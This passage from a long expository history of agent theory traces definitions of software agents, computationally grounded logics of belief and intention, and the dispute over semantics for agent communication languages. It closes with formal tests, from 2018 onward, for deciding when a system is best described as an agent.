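| Specification | telling a programmer what the agent must do | No programmer can meet the requirement |
| Knowledge representation | giving a program formulas to reason with | The program would expect other agents to have drawn conclusions that they have not |
| Philosophy or cognitive science | explaining what belief is | People are not omniscient, so the theory is false of them |

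Using a theory for knowledge representation also requires an algorithm that reasons with it. Even for first-order logic, no algorithm can determine in every case whether one statement follows from others. Wooldridge and Jennings note that logics with added operators for belief, desire and time tend to be much worse in this respect.

The specification view allows a designer to use the word "belief" without deciding whether machines really have beliefs. If she says which behaviour or states would satisfy her requirements, a programmer can follow them even if philosophers eventually agree that no machine believes anything. For the same reason, the fact that a program meets the requirements is not evidence that it really has beliefs. A philosopher's theory of belief does depend on whether beliefs exist, because without them it would have nothing to describe.

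Wooldridge and Jennings don't hold this view consistently. They complain that possible worlds are not a *realistic* model of agents with limited resources, which is an objection to a description rather than a specification. When they discuss architectures, they warn that without a good theoretical model of an agent "we shall never really understand why it works". Understanding why an existing program works requires an explanation, and a specification only states what the program should do.

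Their definition of an agent is about descriptions too, and it can conflict with the idea of a theory as a specification. A circuit from Rosenschein and Kaelbling's compiler meets a specification written in terms of knowledge, but its simplest description might well be the diagram of its gates. If so, something could satisfy a theory of agents without being an agent. To rule this out, Wooldridge and Jennings would have to show that whatever satisfies the specification is also best described by its attitudes, and they don't argue for that in the survey.

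### A payroll program and a thermostat

Other researchers responded mostly to the weak notion. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser of the University of Memphis often heard from acquaintances that agents sounded just like computer programs. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), they compared ten definitions and repeatedly asked whether these would count an ordinary payroll program as an agent. One definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, counts anything as an agent if it can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Every program meets this definition if receiving input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting.

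Franklin and Graesser took only the list of four properties from Wooldridge and Jennings. In the version printed the following year, Franklin and Graesser (1997) cite the workshop survey as published in 1995 as the source of the list, so the weak notion had evidently entered that text too by then. They wondered about a payroll program with a graphical interface and "a decidedly primitive communication language", which might count as social ability. But this objection overlooks pro-activeness, because a payroll program that waits for somebody to run it doesn't take the initiative. The definition by the intentional stance excludes the program even more easily, because it is simpler to say that it multiplies hours by rates of pay than to describe its beliefs.

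Franklin and Graesser proposed their own definition. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions affect what it will sense later. The payroll program doesn't meet this definition because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because after each run it "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. A spelling checker that runs on request fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects words while the user is typing might be an agent. Whether something is an agent also depends on its surroundings, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark.

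A thermostat meets all these conditions, as does a bacterium. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result. They expected any definition to fail in extreme cases, and quoted Russell and Norvig's view that the notion of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". Their definition does not mention beliefs, but it does require an agent to pursue "its own agenda". They explain that a software agent pursues goals that some other agent designed into it, so it is hard to say why the agenda is the thermostat's own and not the heating engineer's.

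### Beliefs as an optional extra

Hyacinth Nwana, a researcher at the telephone company BT, put the chance of a consensus on a definition at "nil" in *Software agents* (Nwana, 1996). He argued that researchers do not own the word, which people also use for travel agents and estate agents, and that within computing it covers very different kinds of work. When he had to define an agent, he called it a software or hardware component that can accomplish tasks on behalf of its user. He preferred to sort agents into types, using three main attributes: autonomy, cooperation and learning. Most expert systems, such as MYCIN, are not agents in his scheme because they neither cooperate nor learn.

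Nwana lists beliefs, desires and intentions among the secondary attributes, along with truthfulness and emotion, and says they provide for a stronger definition of agenthood. This reverses the order of the 1994 argument, which ruled out everything else and left only beliefs and desires. Nwana's reasons were practical. He wanted to survey everything that people were calling agents, including programs that filtered mail or searched the Internet, and few of their developers used a logic of belief.

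Nwana also made a complaint that bears more directly on the definition. Quoting the researcher Lenny Foner, he said that software sellers described their products in human terms and then concluded from this that the products must be agents. He called such arguments circular and said the same was true of some agents in the research literature. He did not apply the charge to Wooldridge and Jennings' definition, and the charge doesn't refute it, because under their test describing a product in human terms proves nothing until one has shown that no simpler description will do. But the charge does apply to anyone who uses their definition and skips that comparison, which takes far more work than writing the description.

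### The definition without attitudes

In 1998 Jennings and Wooldridge, writing with Katia Sycara of Carnegie Mellon University, defined an agent without mentioning mental attitudes, as a computer system, situated in some environment, that is "capable of flexible autonomous action in order to meet its design objectives". "Situated" means that it receives input from its environment through sensors and can act to change that environment. This rules out MYCIN, which dealt with patients only through other people. "Flexible" means responsive, pro-active and social. Thermostats and xbiff are situated and autonomous but not flexible, so they aren't agents under this definition.

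This wording does not occur in the 1995 survey, although writers sometimes credit it to that paper. In the manuscript that Wooldridge and Jennings revised in January 1995, "situated" appears in discussions of Brooks's robots and of Rosenschein and Kaelbling's automata, and "design objectives" does not appear. The mistake is understandable, because Jennings and colleagues say they adapted their definition from the survey. They adapted its weak notion of agency, keeping the four properties, grouping three of them under "flexible", and adding the environment and the objectives.

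They gave no reason for leaving out the intentional stance. They wanted to bring some order to a field that included commercial software and interface design as well as logic, and the weak notion had always been the less controversial of the two. Beliefs and goals still appear in the article, but as parts of particular designs. For example, the top layer of a layered agent typically represents what other agents believe and want.

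The new definition avoids the questions about simplicity and convenience, but it needs its own test, since engineers may disagree about how flexible a program has to be. It also changes whose purposes matter. In 1995 an agent was a system that one could best understand by asking what the system wanted. Under the 1998 definition, the design objectives could belong entirely to the engineer, and a system can meet them without representing them or having any attitude towards them.

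## 1995–2004: Whether attitudes can be checked against a program

Engineers can build a program that meets its design objectives without asking what it believes, but if they specify it in terms of beliefs and intentions, as Wooldridge and Jennings do, they need a way to tell whether the finished program meets the specification. For example, if a scheduling program must never send an invitation unless it believes the room is free, someone first has to define which of its states count as that belief. Defining an attitude this way is called grounding, and without it nobody can show that the program breaks the rule.

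### What there is to inspect

In 1998 Singh and his colleague Michael Huhns described three ways to use concepts such as belief and intention in building an agent. Each leaves something different to inspect:

| Use of the concepts | Example | What one could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| The program stores attitudes as formulas, and a theorem prover draws conclusions from them | Artimis, a system that gives people information through spoken dialogue | The formulas and the rules of proof |
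| The program stores attitudes as data, and ordinary procedures work on them | The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) | The data and the procedures |
| The designer thinks in terms of attitudes, but the program stores none | A simple finite-state machine | The machine's states, and the designer's account of what they mean |

A theorem prover makes the meaning of the stored formulas clearer, while procedures run faster. Huhns and Singh stress that the designer ascribes the attitudes in all three cases. They add that the designer has to consider both the program's data and how those data are linked to its sensors and actions. For example, a database entry that no sensor ever updates is a poor candidate for a belief about the weather, even if it is labelled as one.

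### Reading attitudes off the data

In 1995 Wooldridge defined attitudes in terms of stored data for MYWORLD, a testbed that runs several agents side by side, each programmed in the style of Shoham's agent-oriented programming. He defined the states a MYWORLD system can be in and the possible steps from one state to the next. Running the system produces a history, a sequence of these states, and he used these histories to give meaning to a logic of the agents' attitudes. Wooldridge and Jennings trace the method to his 1992 doctoral thesis. In the thesis he aimed to specify and verify realistic systems rather than to find a general theory of agents.

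In a logic of this kind, "agent 1 believes that the block is in room 3" is true at step 12 if agent 1's store of beliefs contains that sentence at step 12. A designer might require that an agent intend to fetch a block only when it believes the block is in some particular room. She can search a recorded history for violations, but even if she finds none, a later run could contain one. She can also use the definitions of the states and steps to try to prove that no possible history contains a violation.

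Beliefs defined in this way have only the logical properties that the program gives them. An agent that looks up facts and never combines them does not believe all their consequences, so a logic that assumes it does, a property called logical omniscience, describes the program incorrectly. Choosing weaker axioms can correct this.

However, the definition applies only to MYWORLD agents. It also relies on the programmer's labels being correct, so Shoham's requirement that the theory match the everyday sense of the word is still needed.

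### Why the BDI logics were not grounded

*Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (Wooldridge, 2000) made this a general requirement. A theory of agency is computationally grounded if one can interpret it in terms of a concrete model of computation. Wooldridge considered such grounding essential to any claim that a theory expresses properties of real systems.

Logics of time meet the requirement easily. A formula such as "the printer eventually stops" is true or false of a sequence of states, and a running program produces such a sequence. The logic of knowledge also meets this requirement if, as in Rosenschein's situated automata, the possible worlds are states the system could really be in.

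The standard BDI logics have no such link. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, what an agent intends depends on its intention worlds. The modeller stipulates which worlds these are, and the logic provides no way to work them out from a program's code. One engineer might hold that an air-traffic program intends the aircraft to land on time, and another that it intends them to save fuel. Each could choose a set of worlds that satisfies the axioms, and neither could refute the other from the program's code.

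### What is visible, perceived and known

Wooldridge illustrated his requirement with VSK logic, which Wooldridge and Lomuscio (1999) had based on a model of an agent resembling a finite-state machine. The logic distinguishes what is true of the environment from what is visible (available for the agent to find out), what the agent perceives, and what it knows. Its three operators all work in the same way:

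- Vφ, "φ is visible", holds if φ is true in every state that looks the same as the present one.
- Sφ, "the agent perceives φ", holds if φ is true in every state that would give its sensors the same reading.
- Kφ, "the agent knows φ", holds if φ is true in every state in which its memory would have the same contents.

For example, suppose a scheduling program has a heat sensor that counts the people in a meeting room. The program stores one bit, which is on whenever the count is above zero. Suppose too that anyone looking into the room could count the people and see whether the lights are on, but could not tell whether the projector is broken. The room has five possible states:

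| State | People | Lights | Projector | Sensor reading | Stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | five | on | broken | 5 | on |
| 2 | five | on | working | 5 | on |
| 3 | five | off | working | 5 | on |
| 4 | one | on | working | 1 | on |
| 5 | none | off | working | 0 | off |

If the room is in state 1, the projector is broken, but this is not visible, because state 2 looks the same. It is visible that the lights are on, since they are on in both states. But the program does not perceive this, because the sensor would also read 5 in state 3, where the lights are off. The program does perceive that there are five people, but it doesn't know this, because the bit would also be on in state 4. It knows only that the room is occupied.

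The three gaps need different repairs. With more memory, the program would know that there are five people. It would need another sensor to find out about the lights, and no sensor that only looks into the room could detect the broken projector.

In *A Logic of Visibility, Perception, and Knowledge*, Wooldridge and Lomuscio (2000) prove results linking formulas to features of the agent. For instance, Vφ → Sφ holds for every φ if the sensors register every visible difference, and Sφ → Kφ holds if the memory preserves every difference in the readings. An engineer can therefore confirm or refute such formulas by examining the machine.

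VSK logic shows what a grounded theory looks like, but it has nothing corresponding to desire or intention, and its K is knowledge, so it can't represent a false belief. Su and colleagues (2005), in *Computationally Grounded Model of BDI-Agents*, later extended the approach to all three BDI attitudes, basing them on the agent's observations and representing each as a set of possible runs of the system. Once the sets are given, a claim about an agent's desires can be checked. But the designer has to decide which runs the agent desires, because the program's code doesn't determine them.

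### AgentSpeak(L) and the state of the interpreter

Rao started from the programs instead. In 1996 he published AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language based on PRS. He defined exactly how its interpreter works and suggested that an outside observer could ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions to the running program.

An AgentSpeak(L) program consists mainly of beliefs and plans. A plan for booking a flight might look like this:

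+!seat(sydney) : on_sale(sydney) ← !paid(sydney); confirm(sydney).

As in PRS, the plan has a triggering event (the new goal of having a seat to Sydney), a precondition (the agent believes that seats are on sale) and a body. In the body, after the arrow, the agent achieves the subgoal of having paid and then confirms the booking.

Rafael Bordini and Álvaro Moreira turned Rao's suggestion into definitions, which they published in full in 2004. An AgentSpeak(L) agent believes whatever its base of beliefs supports. It intends p if p is a goal for which it has adopted a plan, and that plan is still on one of its stacks, even if the stack is waiting for a subgoal. It desires p if it intends p, or if p is a new goal waiting in the queue of events. As the assistant books a seat, its attitudes change as follows:

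| Moment | It desires | It intends |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner's request arrives | the seat | nothing |
| The interpreter adopts the plan above | the seat | the seat |
| The plan reaches its subgoal | the seat, and having paid | the seat |
| The interpreter adopts a plan for paying | the seat, and having paid | the seat, and having paid |

Rao and Georgeff had listed nine principles about which attitudes should be consistent with one another and which should not imply one another. Bordini and Moreira proved from the interpreter's rules which of these principles AgentSpeak(L) agents satisfy. For example, an agent can desire something without intending it, as the table illustrates. It always desires what it intends, because its desires are defined to include its intentions.

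On these definitions, the dental patient does not intend her pain, even if she is certain that fillings hurt, because an agent intends pain only if one of its adopted plans has pain as a goal. An agent also doesn't intend every logical truth. But its intentions now depend on how the programmer worded its goals. An agent with the goal "seat booked" does not intend "place reserved", even if the programmer regards them as the same.

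Since the definitions refer only to the interpreter's state, a computer can test claims about an agent's attitudes. Bordini and others wrote tools that translate AgentSpeak programs, along with the properties to be tested, into the input languages of model checkers, which are programs that search the states a system can reach for one that breaks a requirement. The number of states grows so fast that the tools have to simplify a program first. In *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006) describe MABLE, a language they designed for such checking. Its agents have data structures for their beliefs, desires and intentions.

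This work makes attitudes checkable by redefining them, but it doesn't show that the programs obey Rao and Georgeff's logic. Like a PRS agent, an AgentSpeak(L) agent may have no belief about whether its plan could succeed, although the logic requires it to have one.

### Sloman's alternative

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, thought researchers should study the architecture of a mind before choosing words for its states. He objected that the intentional stance assumes rationality. An insect uses information about its surroundings to control its flight, but it may be neither rational nor irrational, since it does not weigh reasons. The assumption also describes some human states badly. For example, a grieving woman may sincerely intend to work but be unable to keep her mind on it.

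Sloman explained such cases by how information flows through a system. In his account, a human mind combines mechanisms that react to events, mechanisms that consider possible actions before choosing one, and mechanisms that monitor and redirect its thinking. In grief, thoughts of the dead person keep taking over the mourner's attention, so the monitoring mechanisms partly lose control. An agent without monitoring mechanisms has no such control to lose, so it could not grieve in the same way. Describing a system at this level takes more than observing its behaviour, but it does not require knowledge of its neurons or circuits.

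Wooldridge starts with the concept of knowledge and asks which states of a program fit it, whereas Sloman starts with the architecture and expects different architectures to need different concepts. On Sloman's approach, one can describe what information Rosenschein's circuit for wet ground has and how it uses that information, and do the same for a program that reasons with sentences. There is then little point in arguing over whether the two have beliefs in the same sense.

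This is a good way to understand a single system, but it is less helpful to an engineer whose agent must deal with other companies' agents. She doesn't know their architectures, which their owners may want to keep secret. She needs rules that apply to all the agents, and the attempt to write such rules for messages led to the sharpest dispute about grounding.

### What it takes to inform somebody

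In the 1990s two languages competed to become the standard for messages between agents. A US defence research programme had produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, based its draft on Arcol, a language from France Télécom. Each message in these languages has a type, such as informing or requesting, and researchers borrowed the meanings of the types from theories of human speech.

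Those theories explain what people do with words partly by what they believe and intend. In Arcol, an agent may inform another that it is raining only if it believes this itself, believes that the other does not already believe it, and intends the other to believe it. FIPA relaxed some of Arcol's conditions but still defined messages by mental states.

Singh argued in 1998 that nobody could test whether an agent followed such rules. Suppose an agent called Avi informs another, Bob, that it is raining. One could require Avi's program to have a data structure called "beliefs" that contains the word "raining", but most practical agents have no such structure. Besides, two agents with identical structures might use them so differently that we would hesitate to say they have the same beliefs. If no structure is required, however, people can claim whatever they like about what Avi believes, and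 a designer could make a program comply just by adding the comment "This program is correct".

Singh also thought the conditions were wrong for much of what agents need to do. At the end of a negotiation, Avi may want to repeat the agreed price of $5 to close the deal. Arcol forbids this, because Avi believes that Bob already knows the price. Arcol also requires agents to be sincere, which can't be assumed in commerce. Singh points out that human conventions often work without sincerity, as when someone who bids at an auction is liable for the price even if he never intended to pay.

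### Wooldridge's test for conformance

In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (1998) examined what would make such rules testable. The semantics of a message language is verifiable if an independent observer can determine whether an agent conforms to it. He treated the conditions on the sender as a specification, so checking an agent becomes an ordinary program verification problem.

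The check requires a formula that states what must be true of a sender, such as "the sender believes that it is raining", and a description of the program's present state in the same logic. One must then show that the formula follows from the description. FIPA supplied the formulas, but nobody knew how to describe an arbitrary program by its beliefs and intentions, so there was no description to derive them from.

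Wooldridge's *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999) offered a language without this fault, as a proof of concept. An agent may inform another of φ only if it knows φ, and may ask whether φ is true only if it does not already know. Wooldridge defines knowledge by the system's possible states, much as Rosenschein did, so an agent can know φ without storing it as a sentence. An agent can also commit to doing an action before some condition is true, or to refraining from an action until the condition is true.

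His example is a program of eight lines with one variable, x:

| Line | Instruction | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Set x to 5 | x is 5 |
| 1 | If x = 5, go to line 3 | The program skips line 2 |
| 2 | Inform the other agent that x ≠ 5 | Never runs |
| 3 | Promise not to say that x > 6 until x = 7 | The program sends the promise |
| 4 | If x > 6, go to line 7 | Jumps only when x has reached 7 |
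| 5 | Add 1 to x | x becomes 6, then 7 |
| 6 | Go to line 4 | Repeats the test |
| 7 | Inform the other agent that x > 6 | The program sends this when x is 7 |

The program knows the values of its own variables, so it knows that x > 6 when it says so. It also keeps its promise, because x is already 7 by then. The rules also require the program to know, when it makes the promise at line 3, that it will keep it. It does, because whenever it is at line 3 with x equal to 5, the later lines make it wait. This knowledge follows from the order of the instructions and is not stored in any data structure.

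Wooldridge's language undermines part of Singh's argument. Singh offered a choice between requiring a store of beliefs and letting people claim anything, but Wooldridge's definition of knowledge avoids both. But outsiders can't check the eight lines without the code, which a company selling agents may not publish. Even for someone with the code, the proof for this tiny program is, in Wooldridge's words, "straightforward, although somewhat lengthy".

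Replacing belief with knowledge also changes what counts as a violation. A weather station with a jammed sensor may inform another agent that it is raining when it is not. The station could still comply with FIPA's condition if it believed the report, but it violates Wooldridge's, because no agent can know something false. Wooldridge's condition may suit a buyer who wants reliable reports, but it treats an honest mistake and a lie the same way.

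One can also check a formal rule without its being the rule the author meant. The rule for commitments is

do(commit(α, φ)) → K¬((¬do(α)) W φ),

where "A W B" means that A holds until B does, or forever if B never does. Wooldridge comments that if φ never becomes true, the agent may never perform the action α. But never performing α is one of the cases that the formula rules out. As written, it obliges the agent to perform α even if φ never becomes true. A verifier would hold an agent to the formula and not to the comment.

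### Commitments that everyone can see

Singh instead proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. He drew on the idea of social commitment, which the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi had developed in 1995. For Castelfranchi, a social commitment relates an agent, a second agent to whom it is committed, an action, and possibly a witness. It gives the second agent rights, such as the right to demand the action and to complain if it does not happen. Someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it is still committed, whereas a swindler has no obligation under Shoham's good-faith condition.

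When the airline's agent confirms that it will issue Smith a boarding pass if he is at the airport by nine, the message creates the commitment. A copy of the message is evidence of that commitment, whatever happens to the airline's database. An observer can tell whether the airline kept the commitment from the messages and from whether Smith arrived on time and received the pass, without seeing the agent's program.

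Singh organised such commitments into protocols for particular roles. In his example, a seller must answer requests for prices, quote the same price to different buyers within a specified period, and honour a quote if the buyer replies in time. The buyer's cheque must not bounce. The equal-price rule replaces a requirement that the seller be sincere with one that observers can check by comparing quotes. Jennings' earlier conventions governed an agent's own decisions about its commitments, whereas Singh's protocols give outsiders a standard for judging its conduct.

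These rules have limits too. A promise to pay "eventually" is never broken at any particular moment, so observers can catch a violation only if the public commitment has a deadline. They also need to see all the relevant messages, since Smith may have privately released the airline from its promise. Assertions can still be hard to judge. If the seller states that a machine has never been repaired, observers can tell from the record that the seller is answerable for the statement, but not whether it is true. A seller who believes the statement is false breaks no public rule if it happens to be true.

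Singh still saw a use for beliefs and intentions in designing agents that would keep their public commitments. A protocol could even require sincerity, if it gave some criteria for judging what an agent believes.

### Replies from users of mental semantics

Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin, who had written a semantics for KQML based on mental states, replied indirectly in a paper with Yun Peng. They complained that arguments about semantics had "monopolized the debate" and drawn attention away from practical issues that agent systems urgently needed to resolve. Developers often found semantics the least of their concerns. This may explain why people kept using languages whose rules nobody could verify, but it doesn't answer the objection. Willmott, Dale and Charlton observed that much of the work on semantic models still had to be tested in real open environments, and described Agentcities, a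 large network meant to provide one.

Work on AgentSpeak offered a more direct defence. In *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming*, Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007) agree that there is no general way to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to arbitrary programs, but for AgentSpeak agents, Bordini and Moreira's definitions specify what these attitudes are. The paper therefore defines each type of message by what the interpreter does when such a message arrives. If an agent accepts a message that it is raining, the interpreter adds this to the agent's beliefs, with a label recording who said so. The designer decides which senders the agent accepts, so, unlike Shoham's agents, it need not believe everything it is told.

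This solution preserves mental semantics by restricting it to agents written in one language, whereas KQML and FIPA were meant to let different kinds of agents understand one another. The paper notes that defining messages by mental states arguably has the advantage of leaving an agent's internal structure open. Singh had complained that such definitions force designers to build agents with beliefs and intentions. Both descriptions are fair, because the definition prescribes no data structure, but a designer who wants to demonstrate that her agent complies must decide what counts as its beliefs.

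### The gap after 2004

By 2017, researchers had been trying to connect the logics with the programs for more than twenty years. Andreas Herzig and colleagues reviewed both that year and concluded that they had still evolved separately, with neither doing much to help the other. Few of the logics dealt with how an agent should revise its intentions, and there was no generally accepted, comprehensive logic of intention. Herzig and his colleagues wanted closer links with research on planning, action and belief revision.

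Since 2018 some logicians have given possible worlds a more concrete basis by starting with a stored set of sentences, as Konolige did. An agent explicitly believes the sentences in the set. It considers possible every world in which all these sentences are true, and it implicitly believes whatever is true in all those worlds. The stored sentences therefore determine the accessibility relation, which connects the two accounts of belief from the 1980s.

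Others have continued to work on desires and intentions. *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (2019) connects a BDI logic to programs in the usual agent languages, and concludes that this deals with most of the problems Herzig's group had identified. Links with planning and game theory remained to be built. In 2022, Herzig and two colleagues took a different approach in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-It-That'*, which starts from the facts an agent controls and those it attempts to change. Logics of this type usually have infinite models, which make model checking unfeasible, and the paper's simpler models avoid this. Attempts are also easier to find in a running program than intentions, although a programmer must still decide which operations count as attempts.

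## 2018–2026: Tests for when a system is best described as an agent

A programmer who defines beliefs by the contents of an interpreter's memory can check them only in programs that run on that interpreter. Since 2018, several research groups have looked for tests that apply to any system with inputs and outputs, even if nobody knows how to read its memory. Most start from Dennett's intentional stance and try to replace the observer's judgement with a calculation.

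### Weighing an agent against a device

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device model maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent model specifies a goal and predicts the outputs that would best achieve it. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better description. The go program AlphaGo contains a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead, so one could describe the network as a device. But that would require listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, and "it wants to win at go" is a much shorter description.

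The observer starts with a family of models of each kind and gives each model a weight. She then works out how probable the observed outputs are under each family, given the inputs. If M_g is this probability for the agent models and M_d is the probability for the device models, and she initially thinks the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Suppose a robot takes three steps, each in one of four directions, and goes right every time. The observer considers two possible goals, a charger on the right and a door on the left, and gives each a weight of ½. She assumes that an agent takes the best step nine times out of ten. An agent that wants the charger would take the observed steps with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, and one that wants the door would almost never take them. M_g is therefore about 0.36. If her only device model chooses directions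 at random, M_d is (¼)³, or about 0.016, and the probability that the robot is an agent is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.016), or about 0.96.

Suppose she adds a second device, which goes right nine times out of ten whatever its surroundings, and gives each device a weight of ½. M_d rises to about 0.37 and the probability that the robot is an agent falls to 0.49, although the robot's behaviour has not changed.

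Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a yellow triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agent models had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes. Their device models chose each move from the previous move and what was directly in front of the triangle. Such a device can be written as a fixed table of responses in about 10¹⁴ ways. In the results below, each number is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the moves, so a lower number means a better description.

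| What the triangle did | Device models | Agent models | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Headed for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
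| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the random walk, the difference is 2.47. Since e^2.47 is about 11.8, the odds are 11.8 to 1 in favour of a device, which is a probability of 0.92. But the formula only shows which of the two descriptions is better, and here both are poor. Treating all four directions as equally likely at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either.

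The results also depend on which goals the observer allows. The four goals did not include avoiding walls, though someone might say that the triangle in the second row wanted to do this. In the fifth row, the agent models could change goals along the way. With a single fixed goal they scored 92.14, and the triangle would have counted as a device.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. They also describe an ideal version that is closer to Wooldridge and Jennings's emphasis on the simplest description. It considers every computable device and halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its description, which favors short descriptions, as Dennett's compression criterion does.

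But this version hardly separates agents from devices. A device's program can include a general planning method followed by a goal, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider penalising devices that take a long time to compute. Almost everything might then look like an agent, because the penalty does not cover the agent models' planning, so they suggest giving those models less weight. The shortest description of a system thus depends partly on whether one counts the computation used in reasoning, which Wooldridge and Jennings did not discuss.

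### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) start instead from the inside of the machine. They ask whether an observer can assign a belief to each of its physical states, where a belief is a set of probabilities for the possible states of a hidden world. The observer also supplies a model of how that world produces the machine's inputs. The assignment is a consistent interpretation if, whenever the machine receives an input, its next state stands for the belief that Bayes' rule would give after updating the previous belief on that input.

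One of their examples is a machine that stores a single whole number, k. It adds 1 when the input is +1 and subtracts 1 when the input is −1. One can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is producing its inputs. The first coin gives +1 three times out of four, and the second gives −1 three times out of four. If the machine starts at zero and considers the coins equally likely, then by Bayes' rule its belief in the first coin is 1 / (1 + 3^−k). At k = 1 this is 0.75, and another +1 raises it to 0.9.

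But the same machine also fits a story in which the coins are biased nine to one:

| Stored number k | Belief in the first coin, biased three to one | Belief in the first coin, biased nine to one |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Both columns obey Bayes' rule at every step, so inspecting the machine cannot show which beliefs it has. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that one has to choose an interpretation, though they leave open the possibility that the designer's purpose or natural selection favours one.

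Neither interpretation needs to be true. Each would still be consistent if the inputs did not come from a coin, because consistency depends only on how the machine's states change. The machine can therefore have false beliefs, which Rosenschein's definition of knowledge as a correlation with the world does not allow.

Trivial interpretations are always available, since one can choose a model of the world in which there is nothing to learn. Interesting ones are harder to obtain. In a machine with finitely many states, if every input could lead from any state to any other, the only consistent interpretation assigns the same belief to every state. This holds however unlikely the transitions are, so a machine that jumped to a random state once in a million steps could have no belief that changed, even if it were otherwise a perfect reasoner. The consistency condition is very lenient in another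 respect. If an interpretation makes the machine certain that some input will not come, and it comes anyway, Bayes' rule does not define a new belief, so the machine may go into any state.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, added goals. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the state of the world directly. It specifies what the agent can sense, how its actions change the world, and what reward each action earns. A machine counts as solving the problem if its states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs and it always produces the best action for its current belief. One machine they analyse stores a number between 0 and 1 and switches from one action to another when the number reaches 0.1188. If the number is interpreted as the probability of a hidden condition, the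 machine follows the known best strategy for a textbook problem. The rewards are part of this interpretation only, and the machine never receives them.

Biehl and Virgo contrast their method with Dennett's, which compares how well different stances predict a system. They check whether one interpretation fits the physical facts, which they assume the observer already knows. They apply the word "agent" to the system and the interpretation together.

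McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, instead assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to any series of inputs, but nothing about its insides. The observer attributes to the system a picture of its environment and an event it is trying to bring about. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives that event the best possible chance of happening at least once. Every system has some permissible attribution, for example one whose event will happen whatever the system does. Requiring that no other behaviour would do as well excludes such attributions, but every deterministic system can meet this stronger requirement, and no other system can, so it picks out predictable systems rather than those people would call agents.

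McGregor and colleagues also show that beliefs and goals inferred from behaviour depend closely on each other. Suppose a robot throws darts at a target and can't see whether it has hit. To maximise its chance of at least one hit, it should aim the second dart as if the first had missed, because the second matters only in that case. An observer could therefore conclude that the robot believes the first dart missed, even if that dart very probably hit. They call this way of updating beliefs value-laden filtering, and prove that there is always another attribution in which the beliefs follow the ordinary form of Bayes' rule. Both attributions are permissible.

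Later work has extended these ideas but still leaves the choice of interpretation to the observer. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects such interpretations with the control-theory idea that a good controller must contain a model of what it has to cope with. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) uses a related kind of interpretation and states explicitly that the observer, not the system, chooses it.

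### Changing the consequences of an action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The definition uses this hypothetical because a description of what a system actually does, however exact, can't show whether it does so for a reason. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe as well as any valve, but it doesn't meet the definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

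Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, and gives it enough trials to learn this. Its chance of getting the cheese is now 0.3 if it heads right and 0.7 if it heads left, so a mouse that wants the cheese will start heading left.

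The same kind of experiment can separate ends from means. If the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up, and the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Bratman separated what the bomber intends from the side effect of the bombing in much the same way.

Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into a procedure that labels some variables as decisions and others as the goals those decisions serve. They prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds to every change in the best possible way, which real animals and programs often don't do. The procedure also goes wrong when two agents have exactly the same goal. For example, it would count a person and a robot that helps her as a single agent.

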